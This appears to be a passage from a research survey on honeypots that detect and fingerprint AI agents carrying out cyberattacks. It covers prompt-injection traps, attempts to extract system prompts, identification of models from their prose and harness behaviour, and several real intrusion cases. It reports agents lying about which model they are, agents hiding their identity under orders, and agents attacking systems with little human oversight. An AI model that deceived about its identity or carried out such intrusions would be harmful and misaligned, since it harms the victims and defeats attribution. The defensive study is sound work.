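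Reworr and Volkov describe two of their eight detections in more detail. In the first, the visitor responded to the important message, and its median response time over the session was 1.7 seconds. The decoy then tried and failed to extract the visitor's system prompt. The visitor passed both tests, so an agent seems the most likely explanation, though a truthful answer about its instructions would have been strong additional evidence.

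The median of 1.7 seconds is the same as in the pre-tests, as one would expect if the visitor was an agent like those Reworr and Volkov had built. But it is also right at the edge of the range, and above the explainer's average of 1.5 seconds. The paper does not give a formal cut-off or specify whether it applies to the median, the mean or the single reply that matters.

Using the median can change the result. Suppose a person pastes in prepared commands, so that nine of the session's ten gaps are half a second long. The person then notices the odd text and takes 20 seconds to type `cat8193 /Washington`. The median gap is still half a second, which looks like a machine, even though the person was slow on the one reply that required reading. A stricter rule would also time the reply to the injected text separately. Nothing in the published description suggests that the fast session went like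 this, but a median alone can't rule it out.

In the other, earlier session, the visitor also responded to the injected text, but the gaps between commands were much longer, often more than 10 seconds. Reworr and Volkov say this could have been a slow agent, though they think it was more likely a person who was reading carefully, typing by hand and following the instructions.

A third possible explanation for the slow session is that the attacker was copying the decoy's output into a chatbot and pasting its suggestions back, as early users of PentestGPT did. The model would then have understood the text, and the person relaying it would have caused the delay. Such a session should not count as an agent's attack under the definition used here, because the model did not issue the commands itself, but the session's log could look much like a slow agent's.

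According to the paper, one of its eight detections was probably a person. The eight are best read as visits worth examining, not as a count of agents. The true number of agents could also be higher than eight, because the decoy doesn't flag agents that ignored the embedded instructions.

### Ten addresses and fourteen detections

Reworr and Volkov put the decoys on ten internet addresses in various countries. Palisade's short notice mentions ten countries, so there was probably one decoy in each. The researchers listed the decoys on Shodan and Censys and pointed suggestive domain names at them, including one that implied a development server belonging to Israel's defence authorities.

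The domain names were meant to attract a wider range of attackers. A bot that scans IP addresses one after another never encounters a domain name, so a name can only influence attackers who look it up or work from a list of names. The paper does not report whether any of the eight detections came through a domain name, so it is unclear whether the names helped.

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported about 800,000 interactions and six potential agents after a trial of a few weeks. The January 2025 version covered about three months. The dashboard has later figures, and Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI tools for security teams, published the dashboard's figures as of mid-2025.

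| Date | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 800,000 | 6 | Not reported separately |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | At least 1, the fast session |
| Mid-2025, as read by Dropzone AI | 12.4 million | 9 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The figures are cumulative, and the 14 potential agents include the three confirmed ones. Six of the 14 appeared in the first few weeks, when the decoys had logged only about 5% of their eventual traffic. If the mid-2025 reading is right, all three confirmed agents had arrived by then, and the five later detections came from visitors who answered too slowly.

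The 8,130,731 interactions in the table are a very mixed group, which the paper variously calls hacking attempts, interaction attempts and SSH interactions. They average roughly 9,000 per address per day. Munteanu and colleagues counted about 2,500 SSH sessions per honeypot per day on their much larger network, so an interaction here may well be smaller than a session, such as a single login attempt. The decoys' locations and publicity could also explain part of the difference.

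This matters because the 14 potential agents appear to be visits, each with several commands, so dividing 14 by 16.6 million would compare two different units. Many of the interactions must also have come from visitors who never logged in or never ran a command, and so had little or no chance to read the injected text. Neither the paper nor the dashboard gives the number of visitors who did see it, which would be a much better denominator than the total.

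Very active addresses also add to the total. The busiest address on Reworr and Volkov's dashboard made 156,368 attempts, and the ten busiest together made about 808,000, nearly 5% of all interactions.

The 14 detections are also concentrated. The dashboard lists their source addresses and the countries where those addresses are registered or located.

| Country | Addresses | Potential detections | Of which confirmed |
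|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Thailand | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lithuania | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three addresses account for ten of the 14 detections, with four, four and two visits. The two addresses in India differ only by two in the last number, so they may well belong to one network and perhaps to one operator. If they do share an operator, the 14 detections would come from at most six operators, unless several people shared one of the addresses.

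None of those ten repeat visits was graded as confirmed. The three confirmed visits came from three different addresses that each visited once. A curious person or a researcher who found a server with a secret command and a second level might easily come back to play with it, which would produce this pattern. A slow agent that its operator ran repeatedly would produce it too. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Counting by address gives seven potential sources, three of them confirmed.

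An attacker can rent a server almost anywhere, so the country a visit came from is weak evidence of who was responsible. One visit from Poland or Singapore is no evidence about hackers in either place.

### The authors' limitations and the state of the sensor

Reworr and Volkov point out that their decoys have narrow coverage and that the system detects only autonomous agents, not other uses of AI in hacking, such as faster fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to find flaws). This boundary is reasonable, but attackers could be using AI heavily even if the system detects few agents.

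Their last limitation is that they had tried injections and timing only in a limited deployment, and they call for larger experiments to establish how well the combination resists false positives and evasion. The pre-tests can't supply those error rates because they used prototype agents on one model, and the researchers knew that every visitor was an agent. The pre-tests could show which wording worked best, but not how often the finished decoy would miss someone else's agent.

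Reworr and Volkov planned to test widely used agent frameworks and to look for patterns in the agents' behaviour once they had enough detections. They also wanted to extend the decoys to websites, databases, email services, social media and industrial control systems.

It is unclear whether the original sensor still runs. The dashboard's data stop in December 2025, a month marked as still in progress, and no later count appears to be public. Reworr's personal website describes the decoys in the past tense, which is weak evidence that the project has ended.

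Traffic fell well before the data ends. The decoys logged about 90,000 interactions a day in the first three months, but fewer than 30,000 a day between late January and December 2025. Some of the ten addresses may have gone offline, or a few very busy bots may have stopped connecting. Without a record of which decoys were running on which days, readers of the dashboard can't tell whether a quiet month reflects fewer attackers or fewer working decoys.

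The wording of the injections is also out of date. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tested AgentDojo's "important message" injection on five current models, asking each to send its name to a web address on the decoy. In 30 runs, every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection and none gave its true name, but they still sent something to that address 27 times in total.

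## Detecting agents by what a service makes them write and do

A decoy can collect evidence about its visitors without giving a model any instructions, much as a website collects details through a registration form. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues build decoys that hold something an attacker wants, such as passwords. A visitor gets it only after naming a model, writing several short documents or waiting for a slow reply. An agent that does these things is pursuing its own goal, so it has no outside instruction to notice and reject.

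The name comes from the Book of Judges, in which soldiers identify their enemies by how they pronounce "shibboleth". Pasquini and colleagues want to identify the model and harness behind an attack. Their experiments are good evidence that they can do this, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a given visitor is an agent at all.

LLMmap, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, identifies the model inside a chatbot by sending it eight prepared questions and comparing the answers. The decoy has no chat window for questioning an attacking agent, so it has to get answers another way.

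### Paperwork before passwords

One decoy poses as an MCP server that holds the access keys for a group of electrical substations. MCP has an optional feature, sampling, which lets a server request that the visitor's program run a language model for it. The decoy makes sampling compulsory and adds a field for the model's name. Real MCP has no such field, but the requirement is plausible because a server that uses a visitor's model has some reason to need its name.

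In one recorded attack, the agent was Mistral-Medium-3.5 running in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose harness. Its first message left out every field. The decoy rejected it with an error that listed the missing fields and said to write the model's name as the vendor, a slash, and the exact model and version. Two seconds later, the agent tried again with its true model name. It also gave its client name as "openclaw-agent", which revealed the harness. The error describes the format without giving an example because agents copy an example almost every time.

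After the agent connects and asks for one substation's keys, the decoy tells it to first write an entry for the operators' log about the planned change, a risk assessment, and a note on how to reverse the change. Many companies require records like these before anyone alters a live system. The decoy rejects texts that are very short or that exactly repeat an earlier one, and releases the keys after it accepts the last text.

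An earlier version asked for five texts, and Kimi-K3 supplied them all in about a minute. The decoy rejected one for being under 80 characters and another for no reason, which produced an extra sample of the model's writing. The agent then asked for a second substation's keys and began resending its old texts with only the substation's name changed. A long visit therefore doesn't necessarily give the owner much more to compare than a short one.

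### How much an entry reveals

Pasquini and colleagues use the word "gate" for any point where a visitor supplies something, such as a login prompt or a form. They define a gate's discriminative power as the average distance between what two different configurations would enter there, where a configuration is a particular model in a particular harness:

δ(g) = the average of TV(P, Q) over all pairs of different configurations

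P and Q are the probabilities with which the two configurations make each possible entry at gate g. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q over all possible entries. It is 0 if the two configurations make each entry with the same probability and 1 if they never make the same entry.

Suppose one configuration tries the username "root" in 90% of its attacks and "admin" in 10%, while another tries "root" in 70% and "admin" in 30%. The distance between them is half the sum of the two differences, (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. An observer who sees one username, and has no other reason to favour either configuration, can correctly guess which one produced it at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

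A risk assessment is far more revealing, because two models will almost never write the same one, so the distance is close to 1. This distance is only an upper limit on how well an observer could tell the models apart. To reach it, the observer would need to know how likely each model is to write every possible text, but in practice the observer has only a few samples from each.

Nobody can calculate δ for a realistic form, for much the same reason, so Pasquini and colleagues used simulated attacks instead. Claude Opus 5 designs a decoy and criticises its realism, and other agents attack the decoy. A judging agent then tries to sort the recorded attacks by configuration without seeing the labels. The system also asks the attackers whether they suspected a honeypot, and revises the decoy. These rounds used the five models that were hardest to tell apart, all of which were also in the final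 test, so the decoys may work better on those models than on models released later.

### Which name to believe

Many agents give false names without being told to. Across the three decoys that required a name, 32% of attacks included at least one false name, and 25% included both a false name and the true one. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, before giving its own on the seventh attempt. Another agent, running Grok 4.6, connected 123 times under 69 different names and spellings.

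The false names follow a pattern, which makes them easier to discard. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents almost never gave the name of another current model in the test. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the false names are common in training data, or that some developers trained their models on other models' output.

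The rule for choosing a name ignores names in the wrong format, placeholders such as "test-model", and retired models on a list of names that agents often borrow. It then takes the first name that remains. The rule was correct in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for the first name an agent gave. Among agents that gave their true name at any point, the rule failed to identify only one.

The rule would misidentify an attacker that really does use GPT-4o, because it would refuse that name and accept the next plausible one the attacker tried. The owner also has to keep the list up to date, since agents will presumably start falsely claiming to be today's models once those have been retired. But the rule can identify a model that the owner has never tested, which no method that relies on comparing samples can do.

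### Recognising a model by its prose

If an agent gives no valid name, the owner can still compare its writing with samples from known models. The owner first breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters within each word. The word "rollback" yields "ro", "rol", "roll" and "rollb", then "ol", "oll" and so on. A standard weighting, tf-idf, gives more weight to sequences that are frequent in one text but rare in others. Each text becomes a list of these weights, and the average of the lists from one attack is that attack's fingerprint.

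To make reference fingerprints, the owner runs each known model against the decoy a few times and averages each model's results. The method then subtracts the overall average of these reference attacks from every fingerprint. This removes what all the agents' change records have in common, such as mentions of maintenance windows, and leaves what is distinctive about each model. Finally, the method picks the known model whose fingerprint has the highest cosine similarity to the new one, meaning that the two lists of numbers point in the most similar direction.

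Adding a newly released model takes a few sample attacks and no retraining. Pasquini and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, including sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. These methods did no better on the models they were trained on and did worse on new ones.

### Clues to the harness

The harness has little effect on an agent's prose, but it leaves other traces. A separate decoy imitates the control system for a fleet of servers whose last software update failed. Its log contains three credentials, any of which lets the visitor continue.

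Some harnesses mask secrets by replacing the middle of a password or key with dots before the model reads it. Their masking rules differ, and the table shows what four harnesses pass on to the model.

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole |
| Two-part access token | Masked | Whole | Whole |
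| Three-part access token | Masked | Masked | Whole |

If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, its harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code, assuming it is one of these four. If the agent sends back a shortened token, the style of shortening identifies the harness that masked it.

How a harness handles slow responses provides another clue. When the agent asks to retry the update, the decoy holds the request for 150 seconds without replying. Some harnesses kill a slow command at a fixed limit, which closes the connection. Others leave the command running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open. The decoy also gives the agent several servers to check and answers each check after a second or two. A harness that runs tool calls in parallel sends overlapping requests, while one that runs them one at a time waits for each answer.

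Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules in advance, from the default settings in the source code of about twenty harnesses. The rules keep only the harnesses that fit every clue. They identified the right harness in 92% of attacks. In 44% of attacks, clues that depend only on the harness were enough to identify it, and these identifications were all correct. The other correct answers relied on clues that the model could also have produced, for instance by making one call at a time. Three of the six failures were in visits of only four to six requests.

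The 96% result for Claude Code is harder to interpret because Claude Code ran only Claude Opus 5, and no other harness ran that model. Harness developers can also change a time limit or a masking rule in any update, so an owner who relies on these clues has to recheck them regularly.

### Accuracy in the main test

For the main test, Pasquini and colleagues chose 15 models, a mix of widely used ones and some that had appeared in real attacks, such as DeepSeek's. They could include few of the strongest proprietary models, because most of those refuse to carry out attacks. They ran the models in three harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, except for Claude Opus 5, which ran in Claude Code. Each pair of model and harness made six attacks on each decoy. Every attack had one of seven goals, such as collecting passwords, copying sensitive data or leaving a way back in, and its instructions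 used one of five wordings.

Besides the MCP server, two other decoys asked for a model's name. One was an office that approved technical changes and communicated through A2A, a protocol for messages between AI agents. It required visitors to name their model and harness and to write several documents. The other was an SSH server that collected no prose and whose commands worked only after the visitor declared a model and harness.

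| Decoy | Correct from the declared name | Correct from the text alone | Correct from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A change office | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | No text collected | No text collected |

Most of the accuracy comes from the names, and adding the text raises it by only two or three percentage points. Text alone is still much more accurate than a random guess among 15 models, which would be right about 7% of the time.

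Pasquini and colleagues repeated the analysis with one goal or one harness left out of the reference samples, to simulate an unfamiliar attacker. On the MCP decoy, accuracy from text alone fell from 45% to 36% when the goal was unfamiliar, but the combined method stayed at 90% to 92% throughout. These figures are averages across models, and the differences between models were large. The combined method identified Grok 4.6 in every attack, but it identified Hy3, the hardest model, in only 79% of attacks.

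### Agents with orders to hide

An attacker who knows about these decoys can tell the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the A2A decoy with six models, one goal and three false names. Each agent's standing instructions told it never to reveal its model and to give a particular false name if asked. The agents followed these instructions in 92% of attacks. The accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name an agent declares.

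The text was much harder to disguise. Text comparison identified the right model in 81% of these attacks without the order to lie and in 77% with it. Both figures are well above the 54% from the main test on the same decoy, probably because this test covered fewer models and only one goal. Accuracy would likely be lower than 77% against a wider range of attackers.

Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting the model name an agent declares only if the owner has reference samples for that model, and otherwise comparing the agent's text with the samples the owner does have. This raised accuracy on the lying agents from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names belonged to models outside the reference collection. An agent that claimed to be a model in the collection would still be misidentified unless the owner also checked whether its prose matched the name. The instructions also didn't ask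 the agents to change their writing style, which would be an obvious next step for an attacker.

In *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) also found that forms can draw information from agents when direct questions fail. They built a decoy industrial controller for water pumps and questioned 360 captured agents in four groups: those with no orders about secrecy, those ordered never to reveal their instructions, those warned about honeypots, and those given a cover story as a maintenance technician. Direct questions drew no genuine disclosure from the first three groups, and the agents with a cover story mostly recited it. When the decoy framed the same questions as device settings or diagnostic forms, between 48% and 98% of each group supplied something.

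Dell'Omo and Voltani argue that operators write secrecy rules about conversation, and that agents don't apply them to a technical form. That seems plausible, but the agents' answers were often of little value. In a larger experiment with 2,400 agents, the agents made up the organisations they named, such as "ABC Corporation". Dell'Omo and Voltani consider the agents' answers about their software genuine, but there were nine different answers even though every agent ran on the same model and apparently in the same test harness. Some of those answers may have been guesses. The model was also old, a version of Llama 3.3 without its safety training.

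### Shell commands

Most existing SSH honeypots have no forms to fill in, but they record commands. Trace, which Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay published in 2026, uses the commands an agent types on a honeypot to identify its model family, such as GPT or Claude. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified the family correctly in 98% of sessions.

This is far higher than Shibboleth's 45% to 54% from text alone, but Trace had an easier task. It chose among seven models instead of 15, with one model per family, so it never had to tell two versions of the same model apart. Its training and test sessions also all came from the same practice scenario. In the field, agents pursue different goals on different machines, and both strongly affect which commands they run, so Trace could be much less accurate there. Its approach is still attractive for measuring prevalence, because an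 owner could apply it to existing logs. Pasquini and colleagues also record commands with their SSH decoy, but they have not yet tried to identify models from those commands.

### Bait that models and people handle differently

A decoy can also contain bait that an agent would treat differently than a person would. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques against attacking agents. Most are meant to stop or delay an attack, but a few can help detect agents.

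The most specific technique uses honeytokens, which are bait such as fake passwords or links. A link can contain Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but readable to a model, so a person might see "site.com/page_for" where a model reads "site.com/page_for_LLM". The page the visitor requests then shows whether a person or a model read the link.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested a similar trick with passwords. They inserted a special character at random positions in a password, between 1 and 20 times, and had four models from 2024 copy it. They counted a model as detected if its copy differed from the one a person made by copying the password from a text editor. Some characters worked on all four models, while others were less reliable.

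The test did not include scripts, which normally copy the stored characters exactly, including invisible ones. A script might therefore produce a version different from both the person's and the model's. That difference would be very useful for counting agents, but it needs testing, preferably with several text editors and current models.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' other bait is better at detecting intruders than at telling whether they are agents. Examples include an email with a link whose address contains "thisIsATrap" and a file that supposedly turns off the machine's security software but raises an alarm instead. The researchers expect a skilled human to avoid the link, but a simple web crawler would follow it, and a careless person might run the file. The published success rates for such lures are not detection rates, because a lure counted as successful even if the agent only added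 it to its notes.

A loop of files may be more informative. The first file points to the second for a password, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. GPT-4o identified the loop but followed it again to "double check". A person would probably stop after one round, and a typical scripted bot would not follow the files at all. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suggest monitoring such loops to detect agents, though they studied them mainly as a way to waste an agent's time.

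Newer agents still fall for decoys. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026. Although they told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. Their system labels a visitor a "confirmed" attacker if it uses a planted key or requests a fake page, among other signs. A script can do either, as the thefts of hrbrmstr's cloud keys showed, so the label means that the visitor is hostile, not that it is an agent.

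### Agents compared with agents

Every visitor in Shibboleth's tests was an agent, so the tests didn't measure how often the method would mistake a person or a script for one. The 92% accuracy means that the method usually picks the right model or harness once the owner knows that an agent is present. The text comparison always chooses the nearest known model, so it would name a model even for a risk assessment that a person wrote by hand.

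These decoys can probably rule out scripts more easily than people. The scanner that SANS described sends a correct MCP opening message but would fail at the compulsory model field, and an ordinary bot can't write a log entry on request. A person, however, could read the error message, type in a model's name and have a chatbot write the documents. Kimi-K3 produced a paragraph of about 60 words in nine seconds, which is much faster than a person could type it but perhaps not much faster than a person could paste it.

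An attempt to log in with a masked password is more promising evidence. A person at a terminal or a script would normally get the whole password, so a visitor that tries the shortened one is very likely to be using an agent harness. But OpenCode and Claude Code do not mask credentials, and an agent in one of the other two harnesses may well use the credential it can see in full. This clue will therefore miss many agents, and nobody appears to have tested it on human intruders.

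Research on browsing agents has come closer to the comparison needed to count agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) compares seven AI browsing agents with human users who booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a decoy website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people. However, the tasks were ordinary errands, not attacks, and an attacker who works from a command line produces no mouse movements. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent, but assumes that the website's owner already knows the visitor isn't human.

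*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also uses network-level evidence, including how the visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection. Pasquini and colleagues leave such raw network data for later work because a fair test would need attackers on many different machines and in many locations.

The agents in these tests also had strong reasons to cooperate. In Shibboleth's tests, each agent was told to attack a single target, so it made sense to write three documents in exchange for a set of keys. An agent working through a list of thousands of servers might move on to the next one instead. Pasquini and colleagues have begun a small deployment on the open internet, which has already recorded models and harnesses that were not in their test, but they have no independent record of who or what made each visit.

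## Judging whether a single captured attack was run by an agent

A honeypot operator usually has only the log of one unusual attack to judge whether an agent, a script or a person carried it out.

A clue is strong if agents often produce it and other visitors rarely do. Suppose half of all agents do a certain thing on a decoy, but only one in 200 other visitors does. Seeing it multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. If only one visitor in 10,000 is an agent, the odds rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:100, so the visitor is still probably not an agent.

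Multiplying the ratios for several clues works only if the clues are independent. A visitor that runs prepared code will be fast, make no typing errors and leave regular gaps between commands, all for the same reason, so these three clues together provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

### What each clue is worth

Nobody appears to have measured these ratios on real attackers, so the strengths in this table are judgements.

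| Clue | How a script could produce it | How a person could produce it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a plain-language trap | Only if its author knew about the trap | By reading the text, or pasting it into a chatbot | Strong against scripts, weak against people |
| Uses an unfamiliar tool correctly at once | By looking for words such as "credential" in tool names | By studying the tool on an earlier visit | Moderate |
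| Changes approach after a failure | By working through a list of alternatives | Easily | Weak, unless the change fits an error message unique to the decoy |
| Makes no errors | Easily, once its author has tested it | By pasting prepared commands | Very weak |
| Pauses between bursts | By waiting for a slow connection to time out | By stopping to read | Weak |
| Declares a model's name | By sending a fixed piece of text | By typing it | Weak, or moderate if the decoy asks for it in an unusual way |
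| Leaves files that show a model at work | Only if someone planted them | Only by forging them | Very strong |

A mistake followed by a correction that fits the error message is better evidence of a language model than a session with no mistakes, because an ordinary script would stop or repeat itself. Error-free commands are a reason to doubt that a person typed them by hand, but agents make plenty of errors. In the attack by Kimi-K3 that Pasquini and colleagues recorded step by step, the decoy refused the agent's first message because the message did not ask for the reply in the right format. The agent then sent a corrected message and got in.

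Many attack programs try a second method when the first fails, so a change of approach is only strong evidence about the visitor if a script's author couldn't have prepared for the failure. A honeypot's owner can create such a failure by writing a unique error message that explains the remedy in a sentence. Applying the remedy rules out most scripts, but the visitor could still be a person.

If a visitor's pauses repeatedly last exactly the same length of time, a program's time limit is a more likely cause than a model or a person thinking. The length may also identify the harness, since Pasquini and colleagues found one that closes a slow request after 30 seconds and another that returns control to the model after 60.

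A visitor that gives a false model name may still be an agent. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, about 46% of the declarations named a model other than the one that wrote them. The visitor's behavior after the decoy refuses a name may be more useful evidence, because a simple script would send the same name again.

The best evidence comes from the attacker's own machine. In an unusually lucky case published in July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacking agent had started a file server in its own home directory, exposing its tools, settings and session logs. Unit 42 used these files to identify the harness as Hermes Agent and the main model as DeepSeek. Investigators still have to tie such files to a particular attack, for instance by matching addresses and times, and confirm that the model chose the attack's steps and didn't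 just help write a script.

### Fifty-eight requests through Tor

Mario Candela, a security researcher, set up a web decoy with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework. The pages contained instructions meant for language models and fake credentials in HTML comments, which browsers don't display. Within hours, the decoy received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses by passing their traffic through several relays.

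Candela considers the visitor an agent for four reasons. It switched between curl (a command-line program for fetching web pages), Python and a browser's user agent. It extracted the fake credentials from the comments. It sent requests in bursts with what Candela calls "sawtooth" timing, and it changed strategy partway through. Candela's reasons don't include the visitor following the embedded instructions, which would have been better evidence.

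A security tester could easily produce all of this by looking at a site in a browser, fetching a few pages with curl and then writing a short Python script. Programs that steal credentials also search whole pages, including comments, for text that looks like a key. The requests came about 20 seconds apart on average, which is consistent with either a person or an agent.

The address is a Tor exit node, the last relay before the destination, and many people use the same one at once. The three kinds of software could therefore belong to two or three unrelated visitors. The honeypot's owner can check for this by putting a different fake password in each copy of a page it serves. If the Python program later tries a password that only the curl visitor received, the two almost certainly have the same operator.

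An agent is a reasonable guess here, but the published signs don't make it much likelier than a person with ordinary tools.

### Amazon's 94 actions

The MadPot session is better evidence, mainly because the decoy offered tools that Amazon had invented. It posed as an MCP server with tools that seemed to return cloud credentials and run commands. The visitor asked for the list of tools, took the fake credentials, tested them and opened a second connection over SSH. The visitor then set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, explored what appeared to be an Amazon cloud account, and tried five ways of moving made-up data out.

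Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, published the case on 3 December 2026. Faisal quotes Amazon as assessing "with moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent. Amazon argues that a person would have needed far longer to understand tools they had never seen, and that a fixed script would not normally be able to use them. But it acknowledges that a carefully written script could be as fast.

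Some of the press coverage dropped this caution. The headline of Boero (2026), *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, states as fact that the attacker was an AI agent, and the article adds that it worked almost without human help. A decoy's log can't show how much help the visitor had. A person could have given the agent a new instruction before each change of tactic, and the decoy would have recorded only a pause.

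Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* that the longest pauses in the session lasted between 30 and 68 seconds and coincided with changes of tactic, while about a quarter of the gaps between actions were under half a second. The session took 12 minutes and 42 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Without the very short gaps, the average is nearly 11 seconds. That is an ordinary pace for a current agent, but a person with prepared commands could match it.

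Most models could not have read one result and chosen the next step within the very short gaps. But agents can send requests in batches, by writing a small program or by having the harness run several tool calls at once. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' tests, an agent running Grok 4.6 gave the decoy its true name and then four other names within 0.4 seconds. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that included 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. Code must have sent that burst, whether a person or a model wrote it. Gaps this short are therefore not evidence for or against an agent.

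The most quoted figure, 348 milliseconds, is harder to explain this way, because the visitor supposedly read the tool descriptions and chose the right tool in that time. Reports differ on what the figure measures. Antipov and Faisal describe it as the time between reading the descriptions and choosing the credential tool. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, describes it as the time spent reading, and says the visitor then took up to ten seconds to identify and test the tool.

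A decoy logs only when it sent the list and when the next request arrived, so it can't observe the attacker reading. The choice took seconds on 林's account, which is ample time for a model, but on the other account the network round trip, the model's reading, and the writing of a tool call all had to fit into 348 milliseconds.

Suppose the network took 100 milliseconds and the tool call was 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models write in). A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 300 milliseconds just to write the call, which is too slow. One that writes 1,000 tokens a second needs 30 milliseconds, which leaves time to read a short list. So only a very fast model could have done it. For comparison, Kimi-K3 took about four seconds to send a short request for a second set of keys to Pasquini and colleagues' decoy, using a tool it already knew.

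If the shorter reading is right, code that chose the tool by itself seems at least as likely as a very fast model. MCP servers list each tool's name and required inputs in a fixed format, so a dozen lines of code could fetch the list, look for a name containing "credential" or "secret", fill in the inputs and call the tool. An agent or a person could have written that code a minute earlier. The same operator may also have seen the list on an earlier visit from another address.

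The speed that made the headlines is therefore the least convincing evidence that the visitor was an agent. Its actions over the next 12 minutes are more persuasive, since a script would need a lot of preparation to use invented tools, explore an account and try five ways out. Amazon's "moderate confidence" seems about right. A future decoy could test for an agent more directly by giving its credential tool a dull name, explaining the tool's purpose only in a sentence, and requiring an input that the visitor has to work out from another tool's description.

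### Strix on a hijacked decoy

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had much more direct evidence of an agent. Its *Proof Over Prediction* describes a worldwide network of decoys that imitate AI servers. An intruder set up Strix, an autonomous agent for security testing, on one of the hijacked decoys to attack a French online shop. Strix's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking for permission.

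Here the owner could read the attacker's instructions to the agent and did not need to infer anything from timing. The session log also contained repeated commands to retry, which Zenity takes as a sign that a person was steering the agent as it worked. The attack still counts as agent-run because the model chose the steps between those commands. The operator asked for 2,000 steps, but the agent may have carried out fewer.

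The case is hard to count because the agent attacked the shop, not the decoy. A script or a person may have hijacked the decoy. The owner should therefore record a confirmed agent in the wild, but shouldn't count it towards the share of decoy attacks run by agents. According to Faisal, one of Amazon's imitation language-model servers similarly logged someone directing a team of agents to guess passwords and look for flaws.

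Another of Zenity's captures shows how an agent's work can reach other decoys as scripted traffic. An attacker using OpenAI's Codex accidentally routed a live session through one of the sensors, exposing a scanner for finding LiteLLM servers across the internet and some of its results. Other decoys that the scanner reached would have correctly logged it as an ordinary scripted bot.

### A model named on the open internet

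In one attack on Pasquini and colleagues' small public deployment, a decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. They had tested neither the model nor the harness.

Unless they had since added samples of DeepSeek-V4.1 for the text comparison, the visitor must have declared the model's name itself. It could have declared the harness too, or they could have identified the harness from the rules about time limits and masked passwords.

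A model name declared in the compulsory field is stronger evidence of an agent than one in a user-agent string, because an ordinary bot would probably not get past the field. Agents in the laboratory rarely gave a current model's name falsely unless told to, so if this visitor was an agent, the name it gave is fairly likely to be true.

But a curious person could also have typed it. The timing of the exchange and any documents the visitor wrote would help settle which it was. From the names alone, an agent seems the most likely explanation, by a moderate margin.

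### How investigators knew about the PaperCut agents

GreyNoise counts at least 440 PaperCut servers as compromised. They belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and to some others that GreyNoise couldn't identify. GreyNoise had been following the attacker's main address since early July 2026, almost two months before the campaign.

GreyNoise's timeline shows when the attacker created a workspace (14:44:55 UTC), when the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue (16:04:42), and that eight fake users were added to a private test network. None of this activity would reach a decoy, so the details must have come from the attacker's own machines.

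Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* explains how outsiders could see such things. Blackpoint, which monitors other companies' networks, stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it to the same address. There it found a public web directory containing the attacker's code, target lists, results and notes. GreyNoise may well have read the same files.

The attacker's notes are the best evidence that a language model was involved. They read like an assistant's record of work for somebody else, with one entry mentioning material "requested by user" and another a long scan "interrupted by user". A file called latest.md listed finished work, obstacles and next steps so that a later session could continue the work. The attacker also had Hindsight, which gives agents a lasting memory, and AionUI, an interface for coordinating them. Human programmers keep notes too, but they rarely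 refer to the person they work for as "user", and nobody had an obvious reason to fake the notes.

These files show that a model did much of the work, but the two companies disagree about which part. GreyNoise says the hundreds of agents compromised the servers themselves. They launched the main attack through a second machine on 1 September, over hundreds of SSH sessions, and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

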